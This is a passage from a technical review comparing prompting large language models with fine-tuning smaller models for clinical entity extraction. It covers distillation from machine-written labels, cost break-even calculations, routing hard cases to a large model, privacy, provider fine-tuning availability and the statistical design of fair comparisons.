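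Refined guidelines closed about half of the gap between GPT-5's short prompt and trained systems, for which Kim and colleagues cite F1 scores of about 0.92 on BC5CDR and 0.89 on BioRED. The comparison is rough because those scores were measured on other abstracts from the same datasets. The rest of the gap could come from unwritten conventions, rules that GPT-5 applied wrongly, or errors unrelated to conventions.

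Following a long set of rules also requires a capable model. On NCBI-Disease with the full guidelines, DeepSeek scored 0.55 when it reasoned before answering and 0.29 when it did not. In a pilot test, Llama 3 8B scored 0.101 with the short prompt, 0.067 with the full guidelines and 0.051 with the refined ones. A hospital that can run only small models on its own computers may therefore gain nothing from adding its guidelines to the prompt, but small models can learn such rules from labelled examples. In the Spanish study, the same Llama model scored 0.39 without demonstrations and 0.82 after fine-tuning.

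## Machine-written labels and the cost of each option

The labeller claim, $S(n, m) \ge F(N)$, depends on distillation, which Agrawal and colleagues used for abbreviations. The large model is called the teacher and the small one the student. In extraction, the teacher also has to find the spans and recognise when there are none.

### Training BERT on DeepSeek-V3's labels

Zhang and colleagues tested distillation for NER on Wikipedia sentences in five subjects, such as music and politics. They repeated these steps for each subject:

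1. Draw 100 human-labelled sentences at random and put the same 100 in every prompt.
2. Collect about 2,000 unlabelled sentences. Half come from a word-based search for the ten sentences most similar to each of the 100, and the other half are random.
3. Have DeepSeek-V3 copy out each unlabelled sentence with tags around the entities.
4. Measure the model's confidence in each answer as the average log probability of the tokens in the tagged spans.
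5. Send the least confident half back to the model for re-checking.
6. Convert the tags to BIO format and train BERT on them.

The first version of the re-check used one general prompt asking the model to find and fix any errors, but the model often deleted correct entities. Three narrower prompts, run in sequence, replaced it. The first removes spurious entities, the second adds missing ones and the third corrects types. Each contains ten examples built from the model's answers on the 100 labelled sentences, so re-checking needs no extra human labels. A re-checked sentence takes four calls instead of one, which brings the average across all sentences to 2.5 calls.

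The table shows F1 averaged over the five subjects.

| | No re-checking | Re-checking |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted with the 100 examples | 79.44 | 81.85 |
| BERT, trained on DeepSeek-V3's labels | 83.01 | 84.80 |

BERT with re-checked labels scored 5.4 points above plain prompting. About 2 of those points come from re-checking the labels and about 3 from training a student model by distillation. BERT scored well above the fine-tuned GLiNER, which scored 77.2. This supports the modest form of the labeller claim, $S(n, m) > F(n)$, but these subjects have too few human labels to test the demanding form.

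In further tests on two of the subjects, BERT's score stopped improving after about 2,500 machine-labelled sentences, and using more than 75 to 100 human examples helped little. The choice of model to write the labels mattered more. BERT did best with labels from GPT-4o, closely followed by those from DeepSeek-V3 and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, but it did much worse with labels from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen.

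### When a student beats its teacher

As with GPT-3's abbreviations, a student can outscore its teacher if the teacher's errors are random. Suppose that "aspirin" occurs 100 times in the training texts and the teacher misses it 20 times at random. Cross-entropy training pushes the student's probability that "aspirin" is a drug towards 0.8. The student outputs the most probable tag, so it will tag nearly every "aspirin", and its recall on the word will be close to 1.0, compared with the teacher's 0.8. But if the teacher always skips general terms such as "blood thinner", the student learns to skip them too.

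*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) measured how label errors affect a small encoder that chooses between fixed answers. Randomly changing a tenth of the training labels lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, which is within the noise of a single run. At an error rate of 3.5%, evenly spread errors lowered accuracy by about 0.1 points, while errors between easily confused answers lowered it by 1.3.

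Clinical NER shows the same two outcomes. In *Distilling Large Language Models for Efficient Clinical Information Extraction*, Vedula, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained BioBERT on 2,096 notes and abstracts labelled by commercial models. They scored single tokens, which is more lenient than scoring whole entities.

| | Teacher, F1 | Teacher, recall | Student, F1 | Student, recall | BioBERT with human labels, F1 |
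|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseases | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Drugs | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Symptoms | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.59 | – |

On diseases and drugs, the student gained recall and lost a little precision, as expected if the teacher's misses were random. On symptoms, it missed more than the teacher did. Human labels were still better by 0.05 on diseases and 0.04 on drugs, so the stronger form of the labeller claim narrowly fails there. The student's labels also involved some human work, because Vedula and colleagues used small human-labelled development sets to choose among 31 combinations of teachers.

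The shortfall was much larger in a test with weaker teachers. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) labelled four NER datasets with two open models, gpt-oss-120b and a large Qwen3, and assumed no human labels were available. They trained the encoder XLM-RoBERTa-large on the machine labels and, separately, on the human ones.

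| Dataset | Prompted model | Student, machine labels | Same encoder, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes (18 types) | 66.2 | 65.5 | 82.0 |
| NoiseBench (news, 4 types) | 83.5 | 84.4 | 94.8 |
| BC5CDR (chemicals and diseases) | 74.2 | 71.2 | 85.4 |
| Wikigold (Wikipedia, 4 types) | 73.4 | 70.3 | 79.7 |

The student beat the prompted model only on NoiseBench and trailed the encoder trained on human labels by 9 to 17 points. The prompted model had also been wrong in the same places for about 79% of the entities the student missed and 81% of its boundary errors, but only 55% of its type errors. Some overlap would occur even if the student inherited no errors, because the same passages are hard for both models, but missing entities and wrong boundaries are also the errors most likely to result from unfamiliar annotation conventions.

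Human demonstrations probably explain much of the difference from Zhang and colleagues' results. DeepSeek-V3 received 100 sentences annotated under the right schema, which would have corrected some systematic errors before BERT could learn them. Without demonstrations, DeepSeek-V3 averaged only 62.2.

Merdjanovska and colleagues also tried to limit the effect of wrong labels by leaving doubtful tokens out of the loss during training. When they used the human labels to remove every wrong token, the student scored almost as well as one trained on clean data. When they guessed which tokens were wrong based on where the student disagreed with the machine labels, the average gain was 0.8 to 2.0 points. The hard part is therefore finding the errors, and a team would learn more about them by having a person check a sample of the teacher's labels.

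The test set needs human labels whichever option a team chooses. *Auto-Features* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on car adverts labelled by a teacher model. The trained model had an F1 of 68.4 on other adverts labelled by the same teacher and 55.2 on adverts labelled by people. The two test sets contained different adverts, which may explain part of the gap, but testing only on machine labels would have measured how well the trained model imitates its teacher.

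### The break-even point

A fine-tuned model costs more to set up and less to run. Let $n$ be the number of labels it needs, $a$ the price of one label and $T$ the cost of training. Let $c_l$ be the price of a call to the large model and $c_s$ the price of running the small one on a document. For $d$ documents, the small model costs $na + T + d\,c_s$ and the large one costs $d\,c_l$. The two are equal at

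$$d^* = \frac{na + T}{c_l - c_s}.$$

With invented prices of \$1 per label for 500 labels, \$20 for training, \$0.01 per large call and \$0.0001 per small one, this gives

$$d^* = \frac{500 + 20}{0.01 - 0.0001} \approx 52{,}500 \text{ documents}.$$

If the two systems are equally accurate, prompting is the better choice for a hospital with 5,000 old notes to process. A hospital that processes 5,000 notes a day would recover the cost of fine-tuning in 11 days.

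One cent per call is a realistic estimate. In August 2026, ChangeRadar's *OpenAI* page, which tracks the company's prices, listed GPT-5.4 at \$2.50 per million input tokens and \$15 per million output tokens. At those prices, a call with 3,000 tokens of guidelines and demonstrations, a 300-token note and a 100-token answer would cost \$0.00975.

Caching lowers the cost of prompts that start with the same text, because the provider can reuse its earlier computation. The tracker listed cached input at a tenth of the normal price. If the 3,000 fixed tokens are cached, the call costs \$0.003 and the break-even point rises to about 179,000 documents. Demonstrations retrieved separately for each note get little or no discount, so a fixed set of examples is cheaper and also needs fewer labels. Caching does not reduce the price of output. If the model writes 500 tokens of reasoning before answering,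 billed as output, the cached call costs \$0.0105 and the break-even point falls to 50,000 documents.

| Change to the invented example | Extra setup cost of the small model | Saving per document | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | \$520 | \$0.0099 | 52,500 |
| Prompted system also needs 100 labels | \$420 | \$0.0099 | 42,400 |
| Both use the same 100 labels; the large model labels 2,000 texts at 2.5 calls each | \$70 | \$0.0099 | 7,100 |
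| Cached prompt | \$520 | \$0.0029 | 179,000 |
| Each schema change needs 200 new labels and retraining | \$220 per change | \$0.0099 | 22,200 between changes |

Distillation has by far the lowest break-even point, because the large model's 5,000 labelling calls cost \$50 while the 400 human labels they replace cost \$400. Zhang and colleagues estimate a similar difference from real prices, at \$42.85 for human annotation of 100 sentences about artificial intelligence and \$0.41 for DeepSeek-V3's. Training with 100 human and 1,000 machine labels cost \$46.98 and gave an F1 of 76.1, whereas an earlier method with 450 human labels cost \$192.74 and scored 70.1. Because the methods differ, the six-point gap does not measure label quality.

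The last row of the table assumes that the hospital pays for the encoder again after each schema change. If the hospital adds a field every 10,000 notes, the encoder saves \$99 between changes but costs \$220 at each change, so it never pays for itself. With the prompted system, the developer edits the instruction instead, but both systems need new labels to test the new field.

The formula also assumes that the two models are equally accurate, but a difference in accuracy can matter more than any of these prices. If the small model makes one more error per hundred documents than the large one, and each error costs \$1 to find and correct, the extra \$0.01 per document cancels the small model's whole saving. The biomedical results suggest that the small model is often more accurate when labels are plentiful, and in that case it may be worth using well below the break-even point.

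### Measured speed and cost

Vedula and colleagues timed their student and its teachers on 100 hospital notes and priced them at late-2024 rates.

| Model | Seconds per note | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|
| BioBERT student | 0.14 | \$0.000187 |
| o1-mini | 0.58 | \$0.0189 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.17 | \$0.00046 |
| GPT-4o | 1.66 | \$0.0159 |

If the setup cost is \$520 again, the student breaks even with GPT-4o after about 33,000 notes but with Gemini 1.5 Flash only after 1.9 million. Cheap general models therefore weaken the cost argument for fine-tuning far more than the speed argument. The student's price covers only the 14 seconds its graphics processor (GPU) was busy. At the \$4.74 an hour that Vedula and colleagues assumed, renting one all day would cost \$114, as much as 7,000 GPT-4o calls. A hospital with few notes can avoid paying for idle time by processing them in one nightly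 batch.

Mathur, Popuri and colleagues (2026), in *Best of Both Worlds*, compared fine-tuned RoBERTa with prompted GPT-3.5 on a text classification task at Walmart, sorting survey answers into 16 topics. RoBERTa needed 30,000 labels at an estimated cost of about \$11,000, then classified 10,000 answers in 12 minutes with an F1 of 96. GPT-3.5 without demonstrations took almost six hours and cost \$16 for the same number of answers, with an F1 of 79. RoBERTa would recover its labeling cost only after nearly 7 million answers, so the main benefit of spending the \$11,000 was an F1 17 points higher. Putting 20 answers in each GPT-3.5 call lowered its cost to \$4.80 and its time to two and a half hours, with an F1 of 82. With 50 per call, 41.5% of the answers got no prediction.

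Training is usually a small part of the total cost. *L2D-Clinical* (2026) reports about 20 minutes on one GPU to fine-tune BioBERT for a clinical classification task, which would cost under \$2 at the same hourly rate. Trying many settings multiplies that cost, and fine-tuning a larger open model takes much longer. In *For clinical data extraction, QLoRA attains accuracy close to LoRA*, Shakya, Khaneja and Wagholikar (2025) tuned the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on 54,000 clinical summaries using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. This took four GPUs 29 hours. With the original weights stored at a lower precision of 4 bits each, it took two GPUs 43 hours, and scores fell by 2 to 4 points.

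### Sending only the hard cases to the large model

A team can also run the small model on every document and send only those with low-confidence outputs to the large model. If a share $r$ goes to the large model, the average cost per document is $c_s + r\,c_l$. At the invented prices, sending 7% costs \$0.0008 per document and raises the break-even point against prompting alone only from 52,500 to 56,500 documents.

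The saving is worthwhile only if the large model does better on the texts it receives. Let $D$ be 1 when the small model passes a text on, and let $E_s$ and $E_l$ be 1 when the small and the large model get it wrong, with error rates $e_s$ and $e_l$. The error rate of the mixed system is

$$(1 - r)\,e_s + r\,e_l + \mathrm{Cov}(D, E_l) - \mathrm{Cov}(D, E_s).$$

The first two terms give the result the team would get by passing on texts at random. The other two, which *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) identifies as decisive, show whether choosing texts by the small model's uncertainty improves on that. It does when this uncertainty is more strongly associated with the small model's own errors than with the large model's. This is uncertain in extraction, because an encoder may be unsure about texts that depend on a rare annotation rule, which a prompted model may not know either.

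In Mathur and colleagues' system, RoBERTa sent GPT-3.5 every answer for which its confidence was below 0.5. F1 rose from 96 to 97.5, at 4.4% of the inference cost of using GPT-3.5 for everything. GPT-3.5 was much weaker than RoBERTa overall but helped on these low-confidence answers. *L2D-Clinical* reports that BERT sent a large model 7% of texts in one clinical classification task and 16.8% in another, which cut costs by 81% to 93% while maintaining or improving accuracy. These savings are based on a large-model call costing 50 times as much as a BERT call.

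*UCCI* (Kotte, 2026) tested a mixed system of two models, neither of them an encoder, on NER. The task was to find cameras, lenses and four kinds of camera setting in search queries for a photo collection. A prompted 4-billion-weight model had an F1 of 0.847 and took 47 milliseconds per query, while a 12-billion-weight model had an F1 of 0.932 and took 142 milliseconds. The system averaged the gap between the two most likely tokens at each step of the small model's answer and converted that average to a probability of error. If the probability was above a threshold, it passed the query to the large model. The system reached an F1 of 0.91, with a reported saving of 31% over using the large model alone.

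That saving is overstated. For queries passed to the large model, Kotte's cost formula counts only the large model's call, but the small model has to answer first so that its uncertainty can be measured. The reported costs imply that about 53% of queries went to the large model. Including the missing small-model calls reduces the saving to about 13%, for a loss of 0.02 in F1. Kotte also used 37,500 labelled queries to fit the error probabilities and choose the threshold. Fine-tuning the small model on those queries might have removed the need for the large one, but Kotte did not try it.

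### Privacy

Hospitals are often not allowed to send notes to an outside company, whatever the price. Vedula and colleagues ran their commercial teacher models through services that comply with HIPAA, the American health privacy law, even though their notes did not identify patients. A hospital with a contract for such a service can use a commercial model for prompting, labelling or both.

A hospital can use a student model trained on public notes that a commercial model labelled, as Agrawal and colleagues did. The student may be less accurate on the hospital's own notes because they differ from the public ones. When Vedula and colleagues tested their students on ten notes from Stanford's hospitals, F1 was 0.88 for drugs and 0.70 for symptoms, about the same as in their earlier tests, but fell from 0.84 to 0.73 for diseases. Ten notes are too few to measure the loss precisely, so the hospital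 should label some of its own notes to check.

The third option is to run an open model on the hospital's own computers, as the teacher or as the final system. The model has to be large, judging by how much worse the labels from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen were. A mixed system still sends notes outside the hospital if its large model belongs to another company. If a hospital has 10,000 notes a day and passes on 7%, it sends out 700 a day, and those are the unusual cases.

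### Which providers still offer fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a commercial model is becoming harder. OpenAI closed its self-service fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026 and, on 2 July, to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will no longer be able to start new training jobs.

Customers can use models they have already tuned only until OpenAI retires the base model. OpenAI plans to shut down fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano on 23 October 2026 and those of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. New customers can no longer get a fine-tuned GPT-4o mini like the one that beat a prompted GPT-4o on rare diseases in Xi and colleagues' study.

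According to Tessl, a software company that commented on OpenAI's decision, Google still offers managed fine-tuning of Gemini through Vertex AI, and Amazon offers it for Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock. A vendor's blog is a weak source for this, so a team should confirm the available models and terms with the providers before it pays for labels.

Providers can retire hosted models, both fine-tuned and prompted. A team that loses a fine-tuned model can train a replacement on the same labels. A team that loses a prompted model has to move the prompt to a new one and test it again on labelled documents. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. Encoders and open models are unaffected because the team keeps the weights.

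## Designing a comparison that can settle the question

A hospital choosing between prompting and fine-tuning, or choosing again because a provider has retired its model, needs a comparison whose result would hold if another team repeated it. Many published comparisons use one training set, one prompt and one small set of test texts, and changing any of these can shift a score by several points.

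### A specimen design

Suppose a group of hospitals wants to extract adverse events from clinic letters. An adverse event is any symptom or finding that the letter blames on a drug. The average letter mentions two, and a third of the letters mention none. (The whole example is invented.) The hospitals could agree on this design:

| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Claim | With the same *n* labelled letters, prompting scores at least as high as fine-tuning, to within 3 points of F1. |
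| Label budgets | 0, 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500 letters, including any that a developer uses to choose prompts or settings. |
| Training draws | Ten random sets of 500 letters from a labelled pool of 1,500, with each smaller budget using the first letters of each set. |
| Test set | A further 1,000 labelled letters, the same for every system, budget and draw. |
| Systems | A fine-tuned clinical encoder, a prompted commercial model, and one open model that the hospitals both prompt and fine-tune, to separate the method from the model. |
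| Prompts | Three people each write a prompt from the annotation guidelines beforehand, and the draws rotate among the three. |
| Encoder settings | Cross-validation inside the *n* letters decides them. |
| Scoring | Micro-F1 with strict matching, where an unreadable output counts as an empty answer plus one false positive. |
| Main comparison | The commercial model against the encoder at 100 letters. |
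| Decision rule | The claim holds if the whole 95% interval for prompting minus fine-tuning lies above −3 points, fails if the whole interval lies below −3, and otherwise stays open. |

### Four sources of variation

If the hospitals repeated this experiment with other letters and random seeds, they would get different scores, partly because the training examples would differ. Bragg, Cohan and colleagues (2021), in *FLEX*, fine-tuned a model on small random training sets. On a task about whether a sentence supports a scientific claim, accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.9 points across sets with 4 examples per class, 5.2 with 8 and 4.6 with 16. On a task about entity types in the news, it was only 1.9 to 3.7 points at the same sizes. The hospitals can't look up the figure for a new task, so they have to measure it.

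Fine-tuning results also depend on the random seed, which sets the starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the training examples. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues retrained models 200 times for each source of variation on five tasks, two of them text classification with BERT (*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, 2021). New starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance as redrawing the data.

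Changing the seed is cheap, so researchers often change nothing else. Their runs then share the same training data and settings, which makes the scores correlated. If one run's score has variance $V$ and any two runs have correlation $\rho$, the average of $k$ runs has variance

$$\frac{V}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V.$$

The first term shrinks as $k$ grows, but the second approaches $\rho V$. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred seeds give about the same precision as two independent repeats. Bouthillier and colleagues found the same limit of two on the task where changing only the starting weights helped most. They recommend changing as many sources of variation as possible in every run. Changing everything except the hyperparameter search took 21 hours of computing for 100 runs, compared with 1,070 hours when they repeated that search too. Each of the ten draws in the specimen design therefore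 gets its own seed and order of demonstrations.

Prompted models have no training seed, but their results vary with the prompt. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models ten different sets of demonstrations, each in ten different orders. The standard deviation of accuracy was 2.3 points across sets and 2.0 across orders of the same set. The tasks were classification and question answering, so the figures for extraction may differ. In *From Pixels to Pairs*, which tested extraction, the F1 of Qwen2.5 7B differed by 6 points between simple and representative demonstrations. The researchers had fixed every set before running the models, so they could not have favoured the sets that scored well.

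The wording of the instruction adds variation that a larger test set does not reduce. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that, for language models that annotate or grade texts, standard errors that ignored the choice of prompt and model were 53% to 70% too small. The problem worsens with more data, because the reported error shrinks while the error from the prompt stays the same.

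A model may also answer the same prompt differently each time, so Romanov and colleagues recommend running each prompt at least five times. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates that if a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions, averaging two answers per question cuts the variance of the score by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. No number of answers cuts it by more than two-thirds. He advises against removing this noise by setting the temperature to 0, because scores could then vary more from letter to letter. For example, the model would always be right on a letter it previously got right 60% of the time, and always wrong on one it previously got right 40% of the time.

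The last source is the sample of test letters. Errors in one letter tend to occur together, because a doctor's unusual way of describing rashes may cause three misses at once. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after correcting for this kind of grouping, compared with 0.44 when treating every question as independent. The Japanese test set that Han and colleagues used has 12,919 distinct entities but comes from only 36 case reports, so its effective size is much closer to 36 than the number of entities suggests.

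### Paired draws

Both systems in the specimen get the same ten training draws. If hardly any letter in one draw mentions a rash, both systems will probably do badly on rashes, and some of that bad luck cancels when the hospitals subtract one score from the other:

$$\mathrm{Var}(P - F) = \mathrm{Var}(P) + \mathrm{Var}(F) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(P, F).$$

Suppose each system's F1 has a standard deviation of 5 points across draws, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.68 when both systems use the same draws. The variance of the difference is 25 + 25 − 34 = 16, so its standard deviation is 4 points. With separate draws for each system, the standard deviation would be 7.1 points.

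The 95% interval for the average difference over $k$ paired draws is

$$\bar{d} \pm t_{k-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{k}},$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the average, $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences, and $t_{k-1}$ is a multiplier from Student's *t* distribution. The multiplier is large when there are few draws, because a standard deviation calculated from three numbers is itself unreliable. With $s = 4$, the intervals are:

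| Draws | Multiplier | Standard error | Interval, same draws for both | Interval, separate draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.31 | ±9.9 | ±11.3 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.79 | ±5.0 | ±7.3 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 1.26 | ±2.9 | ±4.7 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.89 | ±1.9 | ±3.2 |

If prompting leads by 5 points on average, three draws give an interval from about −5 to +15. The claim would stay open under the specimen's rule, because prompting could still be more than 3 points behind. Ten draws give an interval from about +2 to +8, so the claim holds.

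An open result does not show that two systems are equal or equivalent, because an interval containing zero means only that the sample did not detect a difference (*BudgetBench*, 2026). To show equivalence, researchers have to set in advance the largest difference they will ignore, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does. In the specimen, that limit is the 3-point margin.

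The design also produces many intervals, one for each pair of systems at each budget. If two systems were equally good, five independent tests at the 5% level would have a 23% chance of showing at least one significant difference. The specimen therefore names one main comparison. Researchers who want to draw conclusions from all the intervals can correct for the number of comparisons. *evalci* (2026) describes software that does this across every pair, including pairs the user would prefer not to report.

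Two random sets of 500 letters from a pool of 1,500 share about a third of their letters, while two sets of 100 share about 7%. The ten draws at the largest budget are therefore not fully independent, and the variation between them will look too small.

### The bootstrap over documents

The intervals in the table cover only variation between draws, because every draw meets the same 1,000 test letters. According to *Oops, I Sampled it Again* (2024), the usual intervals in few-shot classification have a similar gap, since they treat the dataset as fixed. The bootstrap fills it by resampling the test set. It creates many imitation test sets from the one that exists and measures how much the result moves:

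1. Pick 1,000 letters at random from the test set with replacement, so that some letters appear twice and others not at all. Keep all the events in a letter together.
2. Pick ten of the ten training draws in the same way.
3. For each system and each picked draw, add up the true positives, false positives and false negatives over the picked letters and calculate F1.
4. Average the F1 scores over the picked draws and subtract one system's average from the other's.
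5. Repeat 2,000 times and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the differences. The rest span the 95% interval.

Resampling is necessary for F1 because F1 is not an average of per-letter scores, so the simple standard error formula does not apply. Each repetition must score both systems on the same sampled letters and draws. *MedSNIP* (2026) explains that shared errors then cancel within each repetition, which tends to narrow the interval.

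Han and colleagues resampled their 36 test documents 2,000 times in this way, using the same documents for each system. Their main intervals use predictions from one seed, and they reported variation over three seeds separately. In *Pub2FedIE*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) resampled at more than one level, over nine paired combinations of seeds. They tested whether first training a model on public biomedical annotations helps when hospitals then train it briefly on their own notes. With Llama 3.1, this step improved NER by 18.7 points (interval 15.3 to 24.2) and RE by 8.9 points (interval 1.0 to 17.1). The step therefore helps with relations, but it is unclear whether it helps a little or a lot.

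Step 2 gives too narrow an interval when there are very few draws. With three, about one resample in 27 (3.7%) consists of the worst draw three times, which is more than the 2.5% cut off at that end. The interval therefore runs from the lowest of the three differences to the highest. If the standard deviation is 4 points, that is about 7 points wide on average, while the *t* formula gives an interval 20 points wide. For this reason, *Commutator Memory* (2026) does not treat intervals from three seeds as formal 95% intervals. In its experiments on steering language models, all six intervals excluded zero when every trial counted as independent, but only three did when seeds were resampled.

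More draws do not reduce the variation that comes from the test letters. If that variation alone gives the difference a standard error of 2 points, the total standard error with ten draws is $\sqrt{4^2/10 + 2^2} \approx 2.4$ points, for an interval of about ±4.6. With infinitely many draws, the interval would still be about ±3.9.

### Why the test set must be larger than the label budget

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of test items a paired comparison needs:

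$$N^* = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma_D}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

Here $\delta$ is the gap to detect and $\sigma_D$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two systems on one item. The constants are set for a test at the 5% level that detects a real gap of size $\delta$ 80% of the time. If one system gets 65% of the items right, the other gets 60%, and their results have a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives 1,028 items, fewer than an unpaired test would need. On 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, the unpaired formula gave a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired one.

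As a rough guide for the clinic letters, each item can be treated as one event that a system either finds or misses. Detecting a 10-point gap in recall then takes about 260 events, a 5-point gap about 1,000 and a 3-point gap about 2,800. At two events per letter, that is 130, 500 and 1,400 letters, and more in practice because events in the same letter are not independent. The specimen's 1,000 test letters are therefore enough to detect a 5-point gap, but probably not a 3-point gap.

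The formula does not include the number of training letters, so comparing two systems built from 20 letters takes as many test letters as comparing two built from 500, if the gap is the same. This is a problem because a hospital that can set aside 1,000 labelled letters for testing is not short of labels. A hospital with only 100 could train on 50 and test on the other 50, but the test letters would contain only about 100 events, enough to reliably detect only a gap of 16 points or more.

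One answer is for many teams to share a large public test set and imitate scarcity by drawing small training sets, as Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues did with 100 examples at a time. Bragg and colleagues used simulations to decide how to divide a fixed amount of computing between training draws and test examples. They needed more than 60 draws for a nominal 95% interval to contain the true score 94% to 96% of the time. They chose 90 draws with about 470 test examples each and allowed no extra validation data. Ten draws are far fewer than 60, and the *t* multiplier compensates only if the differences are roughly normally distributed. A public test set also has drawbacks for a hospital, because new models may have seen its labels and its annotators may have followed different rules from the hospital's.

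A hospital that has to rely on its own letters can use nested cross-validation, in which every letter serves for both training and testing, but never for both at once. With 200 labelled letters, it works like this:

1. Split the letters into five groups of 40.
2. Set one group aside. Use cross-validation within the other 160 to choose the prompt or the training settings.
3. Build both systems from the 160 letters with those choices, and score them on the 40.
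4. Repeat until each group has been the test group, then calculate F1 over all 200 letters.

The inner loop ensures that settings are chosen without using the test letters. The result describes systems built from 160 letters, not 200. Any two of the five training sets share 120 letters, so the scores of the five groups are not independent, and an interval that treats them as independent will be too narrow. If a patient has several letters, they all belong in the same group. *IndoNutriQA* (2026), an Indonesian benchmark of questions about clinical nutrition, likewise keeps passages from the same document in one group. Its best fine-tuned extractive model had an F1 of 32.6 in cross-validation, with a standard deviation of 1.3 across the groups, and 36.3 on a separate test set of 137 items. The gap is nearly three times that standard deviation, so the spread between groups can be a poor guide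 to how much the score on a small test set may differ from the cross-validation score.

Some hospitals will not be able to use either method. They can still find out whether one system performs far better than the other, which may be all they need to decide.

### A learning curve with predictions fixed in advance

A researcher who measures two methods at six budgets with several scores will usually find some combination that favours either one. Pre-registration guards against this by having the researcher publish or file the design, the predictions and the rule for judging them before seeing any results. Lucca (2026), in *Train After You Measure*, did this in November 2026 for a task with economics similar to extraction's: sorting one person's emails into types and answering four other questions about each.

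Lucca set aside 135 emails as a test set and drew nested training sets of 50 to 587 emails, keeping every thread on one side of the split. Two small decision models, with 0.8 and 4 billion weights, were fine-tuned on these sets with two seeds. The baseline was logistic regression on word and character counts, which takes under a millisecond per question. The registration contained five predictions, and a script judged them from the result files:

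| Prediction | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The 4-billion model beats the baseline on email type by at least 3 points at every budget from 300 labels | +2.6 points at 400 labels, +3.3 with all 587 | Refuted |
| The gain on type falls below 1 point per 100 labels at 300 to 400 labels | True of the 0.8-billion model, whose accuracy then fell; too few budgets to judge the other | Confirmed for one model |
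| The 0.8-billion model never beats the baseline on type | Ahead by 4.5 points at 300 labels, 3.3 at 400 and 0.7 with all | Refuted |
| From 200 labels, the fine-tuned models' confidence is off by less than 0.10 on average | 0.101 to 0.126 for the 0.8-billion model at three budgets | Refuted |
| No trained system reaches an F1 of 0.3 on the two rarest types | 7 of 36 fine-tuned cases did | Refuted |

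Two of the four failed predictions favoured fine-tuning, since the small model and the rare types did better than Lucca expected. Without the registration, it would have been tempting to present the 4.5-point lead at 300 labels as the main result. Instead, it is one of several results, including that the baseline stayed ahead at every budget on the average of three yes-or-no questions that decide what the email software does.

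Registering the predictions could not make up for a small test set. Each email is worth 0.74 points, and the 95% interval for the baseline's accuracy is about 15 points wide. At 400 labels, the 4-billion-parameter model had seven more correct answers than the baseline out of 270 (135 emails with two seeds). The first prediction required a lead of nine, so it failed by two answers. Lucca judged the differences against the interval for a single system. An interval for the paired difference would have answered the question more directly and might have been narrower.

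An earlier registration, from October 2026, also records a mistake. Lucca had planned to fine-tune the 4-billion-parameter decision model but used its generic base model, wrongly believing that the decision model's weights were not public. The fine-tuned base model stayed below the baseline at every budget, and the paper reports both the result and the mistake. The hospitals in the example could register their table in the same way, with a predicted winner at each budget, before anyone runs a model.

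### A checklist for reading a published comparison

- Which claim do the researchers test: equal labels, full data, good enough, or labeller?
- How many labelled examples did each system use, including the demonstration pool and any examples used to choose prompts or settings?
- Did the researchers give the fine-tuned model suitable pretraining and enough updates, and the prompted model guidelines and demonstrations?
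- Does the scoring rule treat both systems alike on boundaries, unreadable outputs and texts with nothing to extract?
- Could either model have seen the test labels in pretraining?
- How many training draws did the researchers make, and did both systems get the same ones?
- Does the interval describe the difference between the systems, and does it cover both the draws and the test documents?
- How small a gap could a test set of this size detect?
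- Did the researchers choose the main comparison and the margin before they saw the scores?
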